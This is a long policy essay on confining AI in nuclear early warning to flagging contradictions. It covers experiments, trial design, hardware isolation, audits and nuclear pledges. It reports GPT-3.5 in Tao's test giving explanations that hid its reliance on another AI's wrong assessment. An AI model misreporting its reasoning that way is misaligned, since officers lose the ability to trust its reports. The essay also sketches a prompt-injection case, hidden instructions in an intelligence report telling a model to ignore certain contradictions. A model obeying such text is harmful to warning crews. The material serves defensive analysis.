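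A flag-only tool that used a language model to compare reports could have the same weakness. It might flag two passages on one run and miss them on the next, or compare English reports better than Russian ones. None of these tests measured either problem. Developers could use the benchmark's methods to do so, by asking the same question repeatedly, changing the order of the passages and reporting how often the answers agree. They could also plant contradictions in the reports to have correct answers to check against, which tests of advice about nuclear escalation lack.

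### AI as adviser to a person

The most relevant experiment with people is in Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Its 113 participants faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. The indicators ranged from "no abnormalities" to a sudden silence in communications that might mean preparation for an attack.

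One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had written it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments roughly matched all four outcomes for one of the AI groups, while for the other it made one error, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

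In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had always been right, 31.4% launched. The rate was 8.8% for people without an AI and 9.1% for people who had seen the AI fail.

These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 would have launched. Because the groups are so small, the true difference between the reliable AI and no AI could plausibly be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI's output made people more likely to launch, but weak evidence of how much more likely.

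It also cannot separate the effect of the 67% estimate from that of the recommendation, because everyone who saw one saw the other. Another of Tao's results suggests that the estimate may have mattered a great deal. Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, so anyone who adopted the AI's figure would have passed that point without any advice to strike. If participants did adopt it, a rule that banned recommendations but allowed probabilities might have prevented few of these launches. By the formula for the response threshold, a 61% cutoff means treating a mistaken strike as only about 1.6 times as bad as a missed attack, a ratio that many real leaders might reject.

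The experiment does not show that people trusted the AI because it was a machine, since no group received the same assessment from a human expert. Tao notes that people might have followed a human expert just as readily. Some trust was reasonable, because the AI had been right all four times. About 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7% reported any expertise in nuclear security.

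Seeing the AI fail once seems to have protected people against a later false alarm, but that first failure was also a false alarm. They may have learned to check the indicators, or just to discount an AI that reports danger. Discounting it would be harmful in a real attack that the AI detected before the indicators made it obvious, and Tao did not test such a case.

Tao also gave the task to two language models, running each ten times per condition. Without the AI's assessment, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With an assessment from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the assessment and claimed that the warning data looked dangerous. An officer who read only that explanation could not have known that GPT-3.5 was repeating the other AI's mistake.

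A tabletop exercise with human players produced nearly the opposite result. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) ran it for *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study by the Institute for Security and Technology for the US State Department. Specialists in AI, nuclear command and conflict played national security advisers in a crisis among four invented countries. AI's role grew during the game from combining data to supporting decisions and then targeting, and one round included attacks on the decision support system.

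The players said they trusted human sources more than machine ones. They worried that an enemy might have corrupted the data, and that nobody could tell them how accurate the systems were. Some said leaders have learned how far to doubt human intelligence but not how far to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The study did not measure the size of the difference in trust.

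The two results are compatible if trust depends mainly on experience. Tao's reliable AI had a perfect record over four crises, while players in the exercise had reasons for suspicion and time to discuss them. The exercise also recorded what specialists said in a group, whereas Tao recorded what individuals did under time pressure. Sceptical officers could therefore come to trust a tool too much after months without a visible error.

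### AI as flagger

Recent work on nuclear crises has focused on AI that assesses or advises. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations look certain. It relies on theory and on reported uses of AI for targeting in Gaza and Ukraine. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls for repeated wargames that compare players with and without AI decision support. That comparison would be valuable but would not show whether a tool that only flags contradictions works better than one that also gives advice.

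Tao's fifth crisis could easily be used to test flags because it already contained a contradiction. A flag might have read: "The AI assessment gives a 67% chance of launch. It used the same 25 indicators shown here, and none of them is rated high-risk." Some of the 11 people who launched might then have rechecked the indicators, while others might have assumed the AI had found a pattern they could not see.

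Flags would have added little in this simulated crisis. Players without AI could see all 25 indicators, and only 8.8% launched, so a tool could not have prevented many more mistakes. It would help more if an officer faced thousands of readings and could not check them all. A useful experiment needs to give players more information than they can read in the time allowed.

### A trial that would compare the limits

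A better trial could combine features of existing experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, the study of emergency medicine, compared no AI, AI information, and information with recommendations. It used a simulated system that was right 75% of the time, so the researchers decided when it would fail. A nuclear version could use scripted flags in the same way and randomly assign players to four groups:

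- no AI
- flags only
- flags and the probability of an attack
- flags and a recommended action, without a probability

Comparing each of the last two groups with the flags-only group would separate the effects of the number and the advice, which Tao's design combined. A fifth group could receive the same recommendation from a supposed human expert, to show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) made that kind of comparison outside nuclear policy, with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy and members of the public.

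The scenarios would have to include real attacks, because a tool that made people dismiss every warning would look perfect in a trial that had only false alarms. They would also need to include mistakes by the tool. Eight cases would cover the main possibilities.

| What the tool does | False alarm | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a correct flag | A satellite reports missiles, but a working radar has no tracks | The readings conflict in the same way because an enemy is jamming the radar |
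| Misses a contradiction | The same readings, with no flag | The same readings, with no flag |
| Raises a wrong flag | The tool treats one launch time, written in two time zones, as a contradiction | The tool makes the same mistake |
| Correctly raises no flag | Corrupted data make the satellite and radar agree | The satellite and radar both detect missiles |

No tool that looks for contradictions could catch the false alarm in the last row. That false alarm belongs in the trial because it would show whether seeing no flag makes people more confident than having no tool would.

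Researchers would count wrongful launches and missed attacks, time each decision, and ask players afterwards which readings had conflicted. They should also record separately whether each player believed an attack was under way and whether the player launched, because someone with secure submarines might recognise an attack and sensibly wait. If flags reduced wrongful launches but increased missed attacks by a similar amount, they would probably have made players more cautious without helping them distinguish real attacks from false alarms.

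Tao's launch rate gives a rough idea of how many players the trial would need. Suppose that 31.4% of people who receive advice launch in a false alarm, and that the researchers want to detect a fall to half that rate, 15.7%, among people who see only flags. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then about

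*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two launch rates and *p̄* is their average. With 0.314 and 0.157, the answer is about 114 people per group, or 456 for four groups. Tao's whole experiment had 113 people.

Showing that flags are better than no AI would be much harder. If 8.8% of people launch wrongly without an AI, detecting a fall to half that rate would take about 500 people per group. A trial with 114 per group could show that advice leads to more wrongful launches than flags do, without showing whether flags are better than no AI. The number of contradictions people notice might be a better measure of that benefit, because noticed contradictions would probably be more common than wrongful launches.

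Finding 456 experts would be difficult, but the trial would need fewer if each player faced several false alarms. For example, if each player faced four and the correlation among one player's decisions was 0.3, the trial would need about 54 players per group, or 216 altogether, fewer than the number of cadets in the West Point study. But Tao found that people change their behaviour after seeing a tool fail, so the researchers would have to randomise the order of the cases and compare results before and after each player first saw the tool fail. If players decided in teams, each team's decision would count only once, so the trial would need more people.

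*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, used randomised crisis games with players who had at least ten years' experience. Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, so they could help researchers find confusing scenarios before the experts arrive, but they could not replace the experts. In Tao's fifth crisis, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs with the reliable AI, almost three times the human rate.

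Some results would count against the flag-only principle. If players given advice launched wrongly less often than players given only flags, and missed no more attacks, withholding advice would have a clear disadvantage. If players shown a probability did as badly as players given advice, the ban on probabilities would matter as much as the ban on recommendations. If flags affected neither kind of error but slowed every decision by a minute, a warning centre would have little reason to install the tool.

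### What a simulation leaves out

Nobody can check these games against reality because, as Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie note in War on the Rocks, there have been no nuclear wars between states to observe. They consider wargames more realistic than surveys because players have to face the consequences of their decisions, but those consequences end with the game. League and Dawson add that games push players to act, whereas a real leader may have strong reasons to do nothing.

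A president's fear could change the results in either direction. Tao suggests that someone facing a real decision might check the evidence more carefully than a survey participant, and that leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and a heavy mental load tend to increase automation bias, and officers might have years of good experience with a tool rather than four successes in a row. Leaders can also differ from the public in unpredictable ways, as the British MPs did in the survey experiments on automated threats.

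The scenario can change people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected deaths of US troops rose, and a strike that killed thousands of civilians could seem acceptable when the alternative was an attack that killed millions. A launch rate of 31.4% therefore depends partly on how the researchers described the crisis, and a different description might have produced 10% or 50%.

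Differences between groups in a randomised trial are more trustworthy than any single rate, because all participants read the same description and none face real danger. If advice tripled wrongful launches among experienced officers in several scenarios, it would be reasonable to expect some harm in a real crisis, though nobody could say how much. That inference would fail if fear made leaders ignore their screens entirely.

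Simulations also have more frequent attacks than real duty, a difference that researchers cannot easily remove. Players know that something will happen during the game, and a trial needs many attacks to measure how many of them people miss. A real officer may never see one in an entire career. Habituation develops over weeks, so a one-day trial would probably make flags look more effective than they would be after a year. Researchers could add flags to warning crews' routine exercises and measure how their responses change, but the crews would still know that they were in an exercise.

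Games can still reveal possibilities that planners had dismissed. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked the participants and helped move US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. A single game could not show how likely a nuclear exchange was, but it gave officials a reason to doubt a plan that depended on avoiding one.

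## Enforcing the limit through engineering, review and law

A government that wants a tool to only flag contradictions has to prevent programmers, officers and later governments from quietly giving it more authority. Engineers can build some of the limit into the equipment, inspectors can check that nobody has changed it, and laws can make changing it harder. Most existing laws and pledges try to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons, but few do much to limit machine advice.

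### Building a tool that can only flag

No known published standard covers how to engineer a flag-only tool. Arms-control specialists have proposed some of the necessary separations for military AI in general. The other measures in the table are inferences from ordinary practice in secure computing.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection to weapons or order systems | The tool launching a weapon or blocking an order | Advice, or a procedure that makes orders wait for the tool | Published proposals |
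| One-way data links | The tool altering sensor data or controlling sensors | False data reaching the tool | Inference |
| Fixed output format | Recommendations in the tool's own words | Steering through the choice of contradictions | Inference |
| Separation from the warning system | The tool hiding or rewriting the original warning | Errors that enter both systems | Inference |
| Permanent logs | Undetected changes to the tool, if someone reads the logs | Harm that occurs before anyone reads them | Inference |
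| A warning process that works without the tool | A failed tool holding up a decision | Officers choosing to wait for the tool | Published principle, with inferred drills |

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes keeping early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) recommends separating warning systems from the command systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a human has to carry information from one to the other. A machine needs a path into the command system to send a launch order or to hold back a human's order, so removing that path prevents both.

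Separating the AI from the command system helps only if the officer who carries information between them has other evidence and enough time to consult it. An officer who has to type whatever the screen shows into the command system within seconds delays the information slightly but adds little scrutiny.

Kimball also wants automated "tripwires" that disallow nuclear use without human approval. These would not veto a human's order, because they would stop only actions that no human had approved. However, a tripwire that failed to recognise a genuine approval would block a real order. A simple code check, like the locks already on nuclear weapons, would therefore be safer than an AI that judged whether the approval was sensible.

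Engineers can build the data links from optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. One fibre carries satellite and radar data to the tool, and no software fault can send anything back because the link has no hardware for it. A second one-way fibre carries flags to a screen that has no connection to the order system. The drawback is that the tool cannot request a lost message again, so sensors would have to number their messages for the tool to detect and report gaps.

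A one-way link also lets harmful data in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. For example, an intelligence report might contain hidden instructions for a language model to ignore every contradiction involving a certain radar, and the link would deliver them with the rest of the report.

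A small, separate program between the AI and the screen should enforce the output format. The AI would pass it only the record numbers of the conflicting items and the test they failed. The program would fetch the original readings and insert them into a template that has no field for an action, a cause or the probability of an attack. The AI could not display a recommendation such as "wait for Radar C" because it would not write the text that officers read.

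The tool could still influence decisions through which conflicts it reports. It could also pass on a recommendation by quoting one, for example if an intelligence report ended with "We recommend dispersing the bombers" and the template quoted that line. Programmers could restrict quotations to passages that staff had marked as statements of fact, though this would make some extra work for the staff.

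A tool that is separate from the warning system has different computers, different programmers and, where possible, data taken directly from the sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warning software makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 messages and that an independent tool misses 5% of those errors. One message in 20,000 would then contain an unflagged error. If a fifth of the errors came from a flaw that the tool shared, it would miss all of those and 5% of the rest, or 24% altogether, and unflagged errors would rise to about one message in 4,200. A contractor that built both systems from the same AI model could easily create such a flaw.

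The logs should record every comparison, including those that produced no flag, along with the software version and the threshold in use. Investigators could then check whether the tool had applied stricter tests to evidence of an attack than to evidence against one. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate every later one. Investigators who kept a copy of the latest entry's code elsewhere would see that it no longer matched the log.

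The last measure follows a principle in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), which finds AI most useful in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight. Commanders could test the backup by switching the tool off during unannounced drills. If crews needed three minutes to assess a warning with the tool and seven without it, its failure would add four minutes to the assessment. The tool would then have a practical power to delay decisions, which would give an enemy a reason to attack it.

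Su and colleagues suggest adapting a commitment that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which amounted to a kill switch for systems that posed intolerable risks. A flag-only tool is unusually easy to switch off because nothing else should depend on its output. By contrast, switching off an AI that merges all the sensor data into one picture could leave officers with no data to look at, unless the separate readings had stayed on display.

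The Arms Control Association wants modernised nuclear command systems to do the same jobs as the old ones, with better security but no extra software functions, because complexity creates failures that nobody can predict. It also thinks it is too early to use AI to find patterns in early-warning data. Isolating a flag-only tool behind one-way links would contain many of its technical faults, but needless flags would still take up officers' attention. A government should therefore require evidence of a benefit before installing such a tool.

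### Reviews and audits

People can undermine physical separation over time. A technician might connect a laptop to both networks, or a commander might require crews to resolve every flag before passing on an order. Somebody has to check for such changes.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative promotes fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the belief that engineers can adequately test a technology and that it will then behave largely as designed. Most people who build frontier AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

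A review of a flag-only tool would need both kinds of expert. They could trace every cable, try to make the tool display an instruction, and read the crew's procedures for steps that give a flag the force of a veto. A new model or a change to the output format should trigger another review. An inspection every five years might suit a missile silo, but a contractor could replace an AI model several times in that period.

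The Federation of American Scientists proposes a framework with more specific tests. Evaluators would measure how often an AI confidently presents false content, using data similar to what it would handle in service, some of it probably classified. They would test whether operators defer to the machine when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the system and observe both the software and its operators. For a flag-only tool, these tests could reveal invented contradictions, too much trust in flags, and vulnerability to contradictions planted by an enemy.

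Several defence and nuclear agencies would write the framework, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it. STRATCOM knows the operating conditions best, but it would be helping to judge tools that its own commanders want. An outside fail-safe review could correct for that conflict of interest. The framework also measures risk without setting a limit on authority, so an AI that recommended nuclear strikes might win approval by scoring well on every test.

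*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds that military officials from nuclear-armed states should report regularly on their AI tools and that independent auditors should check their practices. In his July remarks, Kimball suggests that the states report to a standing group of government experts from many countries. International reports would probably have to leave out technical details, but auditors with security clearances could examine those in their own countries. The United States has a precedent, since Congress's auditors examined the faults in NORAD's warning computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

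### What laws and pledges restrict

AGORA's *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Presidents Biden and Xi's statement of 16 November 2024. Kimball collects the main pledges by other governments. The table compares the central wording of these texts.

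| Commitment | Key wording | Status | Limits machine launch? | Limits machine advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1638 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Policy enacted in law | Yes | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' affirmation | Yes | No |
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint working paper | Yes | A human must be involved |
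| US, 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President’s decisions" | National report | Yes | A human must be involved |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report | In general terms | No |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Non-binding resolution | Yes | Requires oversight |

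In section 1638, Congress welcomed AI for securing early-warning networks and making planning more efficient, but said it should not compromise nuclear safeguards, which include human action in carrying out the President's decisions. Because that action follows the President's decision, the policy does not limit the advice the President receives beforehand. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while a human gives the final authorisation (*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

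Section 1638 is weak even as a limit on launch. It states what "should not" happen but sets no penalty, assigns no inspector and cuts off no money. A stricter bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have prohibited spending federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Kimball's July 2026 list of commitments cites section 1638 and no later American statute.

Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to launch, which is narrower than some summaries of their statement. AI Frontiers, for example, describes them as agreeing that AI should never have authority to initiate a launch. The statement would rule out a fully automatic launcher, but it doesn't settle whether a system like Perimeter, in which a machine determined which human held the authority, is acceptable. Nor would it prevent a president from following an AI's recommendation to strike, since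 the president would still have made the decision.

The word "informing" in the 2022 working paper can cover advice, but a human who approves an AI's list of options before it goes to the President arguably satisfies the paper's requirement for human involvement. The American wording of 2026 drops "all actions critical to", which may just be an abbreviation but could also allow a government to claim compliance by having one human somewhere in the process. The older wording required human involvement in each critical action.

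The American pledge also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, so a machine that halted a strike on its own authority would conflict with the pledge. However, the drafters may have been thinking of how wars end rather than of vetoes.

Other states have committed to less. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Russia's 2026 report has since partly set one out. Pakistan endorsed a non-binding document from a 2024 summit on military AI that, according to Saltini, contained language similar to the 2022 pledge.

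The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

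The resolution is broader than most of the pledges because it concerns whole command, control and communications systems. The UN General Assembly also warned that AI could distort decisions and shorten the time for making them. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they would implement those policies. A state could do all of this and still let an AI recommend a strike under human oversight.

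France and Britain voted against a resolution that quoted their own pledge, so a vote against it is poor evidence that a state plans to automate its weapons. The resolution also calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which gives nuclear-armed states other reasons to oppose it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the US delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it feared a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

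Su and colleagues report that officials from some states without nuclear weapons feared the principle of human control might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Their objections led the United States to drop the principle from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

The General Assembly put the issue on its agenda again for 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, as WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. They specifically mentioned early-warning systems, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

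A law limiting AI advice would have to regulate what the machine displays as well as who gives the final order. For example, Congress could prohibit any AI in the missile-warning process from displaying a course of action or a probability of attack, and require notice before anyone changed the permitted format. None of the commitments in the table contains similar restrictions.

### Why one state can hardly check another's software

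Saltini points out that even if every nuclear-armed state promised to leave the final decision to humans, nobody would have a simple way to verify compliance. A promise to withhold machine advice would be even harder to verify, because satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos but not what appears on an officer's screen.

Even with inspectors inside the building, a host government could show them one program and install another after they left. It could give them a short code calculated from the approved software. Inspectors could use the code to confirm that a particular computer was running an exact copy without reading the program, but this check would not cover other computers in the building. Governments would also resist giving inspectors access to the software, because it could expose weaknesses in their warning systems.

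A flagging tool and an adviser may differ very little technically. The same language model could do either job, depending on its instructions and the program that controls its output. Much of a tool's authority also comes from the crews' training and procedures. An inspector could confirm that the output template had no field for actions and never learn that crews had orders to stand down at every flag.

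States can still take some useful steps without full verification. Su and colleagues suggest agreements about conduct, modelled on Soviet-American accords of 1972 and 1989 that set procedures for avoiding dangerous incidents between the two countries' forces. They also cite past cooperation on the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Governments could similarly exchange methods for isolating a warning tool without revealing what their own tools compare.

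Verification matters less for a flag-only rule than for a limit on missiles. Secretly keeping extra missiles gives a country a military advantage over one that obeys the limit, but secretly letting an AI recommend nuclear strikes helps only if the advice is good, and it adds the risk of bad advice. The rule mainly serves to protect a state from its own mistakes, so it can be worth adopting even if other states do not, though a government that believes its rival's AI adviser works will not accept this argument.

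### Pressure to widen the tool's role

That belief could spread without much evidence. Saltini describes a security dilemma in which one state's adoption of AI leads others to match it or seek ways to counter it. AI Frontiers argues that leaders are less willing to accept inferiority in AI than in older weapons. China has maintained deterrence with about 600 warheads against 3,700 American ones, but few leaders would accept an equivalent gap in AI.

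Rivals' AI is also hard to assess, so its abilities are easy to exaggerate. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and AI Frontiers argues that both myths contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. A government that wrongly believed a rival had better AI advisers could likewise feel pressure to let its own tool do more than flag contradictions.

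Time pressure in the warning centre could gradually turn the tool into an AI adviser, even if nobody proposed one. An officer who has to work out which of two instruments is wrong might reasonably want the software to show which is more likely. The next version could add the probability of an attack, and the one after that a suggested response. Each change would save time and need little new programming, because the tool would already hold the data.

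Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues more generally that an agent is more useful than a tool because it doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out each step. Branwen adds that an agent can also become better at analysis because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. People who want the best analysis will therefore be tempted to let the system act.

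Suppose Satellite A and Radar B disagree, and Radar C could resolve the disagreement if turned to the right part of the sky. An officer might take two minutes to arrange that, while the tool could do it at once. Letting the tool control the radar would probably improve its analysis. But turning the radar may leave another part of the sky uncovered, and an enemy who knew this could fake a disagreement between sensors to divert it. Commanders could get some of the benefit from a rule, fixed in advance, that turns Radar C after any satellite report of a launch.

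Branwen's argument is strongest where users can see quickly that an agent performs better, as a company can with its sales. Nuclear warning offers little such feedback, which should slow the shift from tools to agents. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that governments are already embedding AI agents in core functions. A contractor might therefore build a flag-only tool by restricting a system designed to act, and removing the restrictions would restore the agent.

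AI Frontiers expects leaders never to hand over the decision to launch. Even if that is right, there is still pressure to let the AI give advice, because leaders form their judgement partly from what they hear from staff and see on screens.

### How much AI should do

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues for giving AI a larger role. Peters, who directs a national security centre at the conservative Heritage Foundation, agrees that humans must decide on nuclear use and choose the targets. But he wants the Pentagon to build models of how Chinese leaders would respond to American actions.

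In Peters's example, American forces consider destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Peters also imagines that the President orders a commander to answer a Chinese nuclear attack without causing further escalation. The model would calculate which strike option was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to provoke a full nuclear response.

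The Hainan forecast compares nuclear strike options by their chance of ending the war. This amounts to ranking them, so the forecast is a recommendation rather than a flag, even though it names no preferred action and even if commanders treat it as only one input. Peters argues that refusing to use AI would be irresponsible if it could predict an enemy's reactions better than people can.

Kimball wants states to bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans and from selecting new targets once a nuclear war has begun. He worries that leaders with little time will accept the response options an algorithm gives them. A tool that only flags contradictions could fit within his prohibitions, though the Arms Control Association might rule it out too, given its doubts about AI in early warning.

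The dispute is largely about whether anyone could know that Peters's condition was true. In his model, the total chance of a nuclear response is 12%. If the real chance were 24%, researchers would need to observe roughly 70 comparable strikes on nuclear-armed countries to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards. They have no such record and could not ethically create one. Even if the 12% were accurate, the President would still have to decide whether that risk was worth taking.

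The same lack of evidence weakens human forecasts. Somebody has to guess how China would react before ordering such a strike, and banning the model would not make a general's guess more accurate. Researchers could compare human and model forecasts of conventional crises, which are more common, and a model that consistently did better would deserve some attention. That would still be weak evidence that it could predict how a leader would behave after the first nuclear explosion.

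A government could accept part of Peters's case and allow these models in peacetime planning, where experts have weeks to challenge a forecast, but keep them out of the warning centre. Planners would then have to record which options relied on a model's estimates. Otherwise, a figure that nobody had been able to test could reach the President in a crisis as part of an ordinary war plan.
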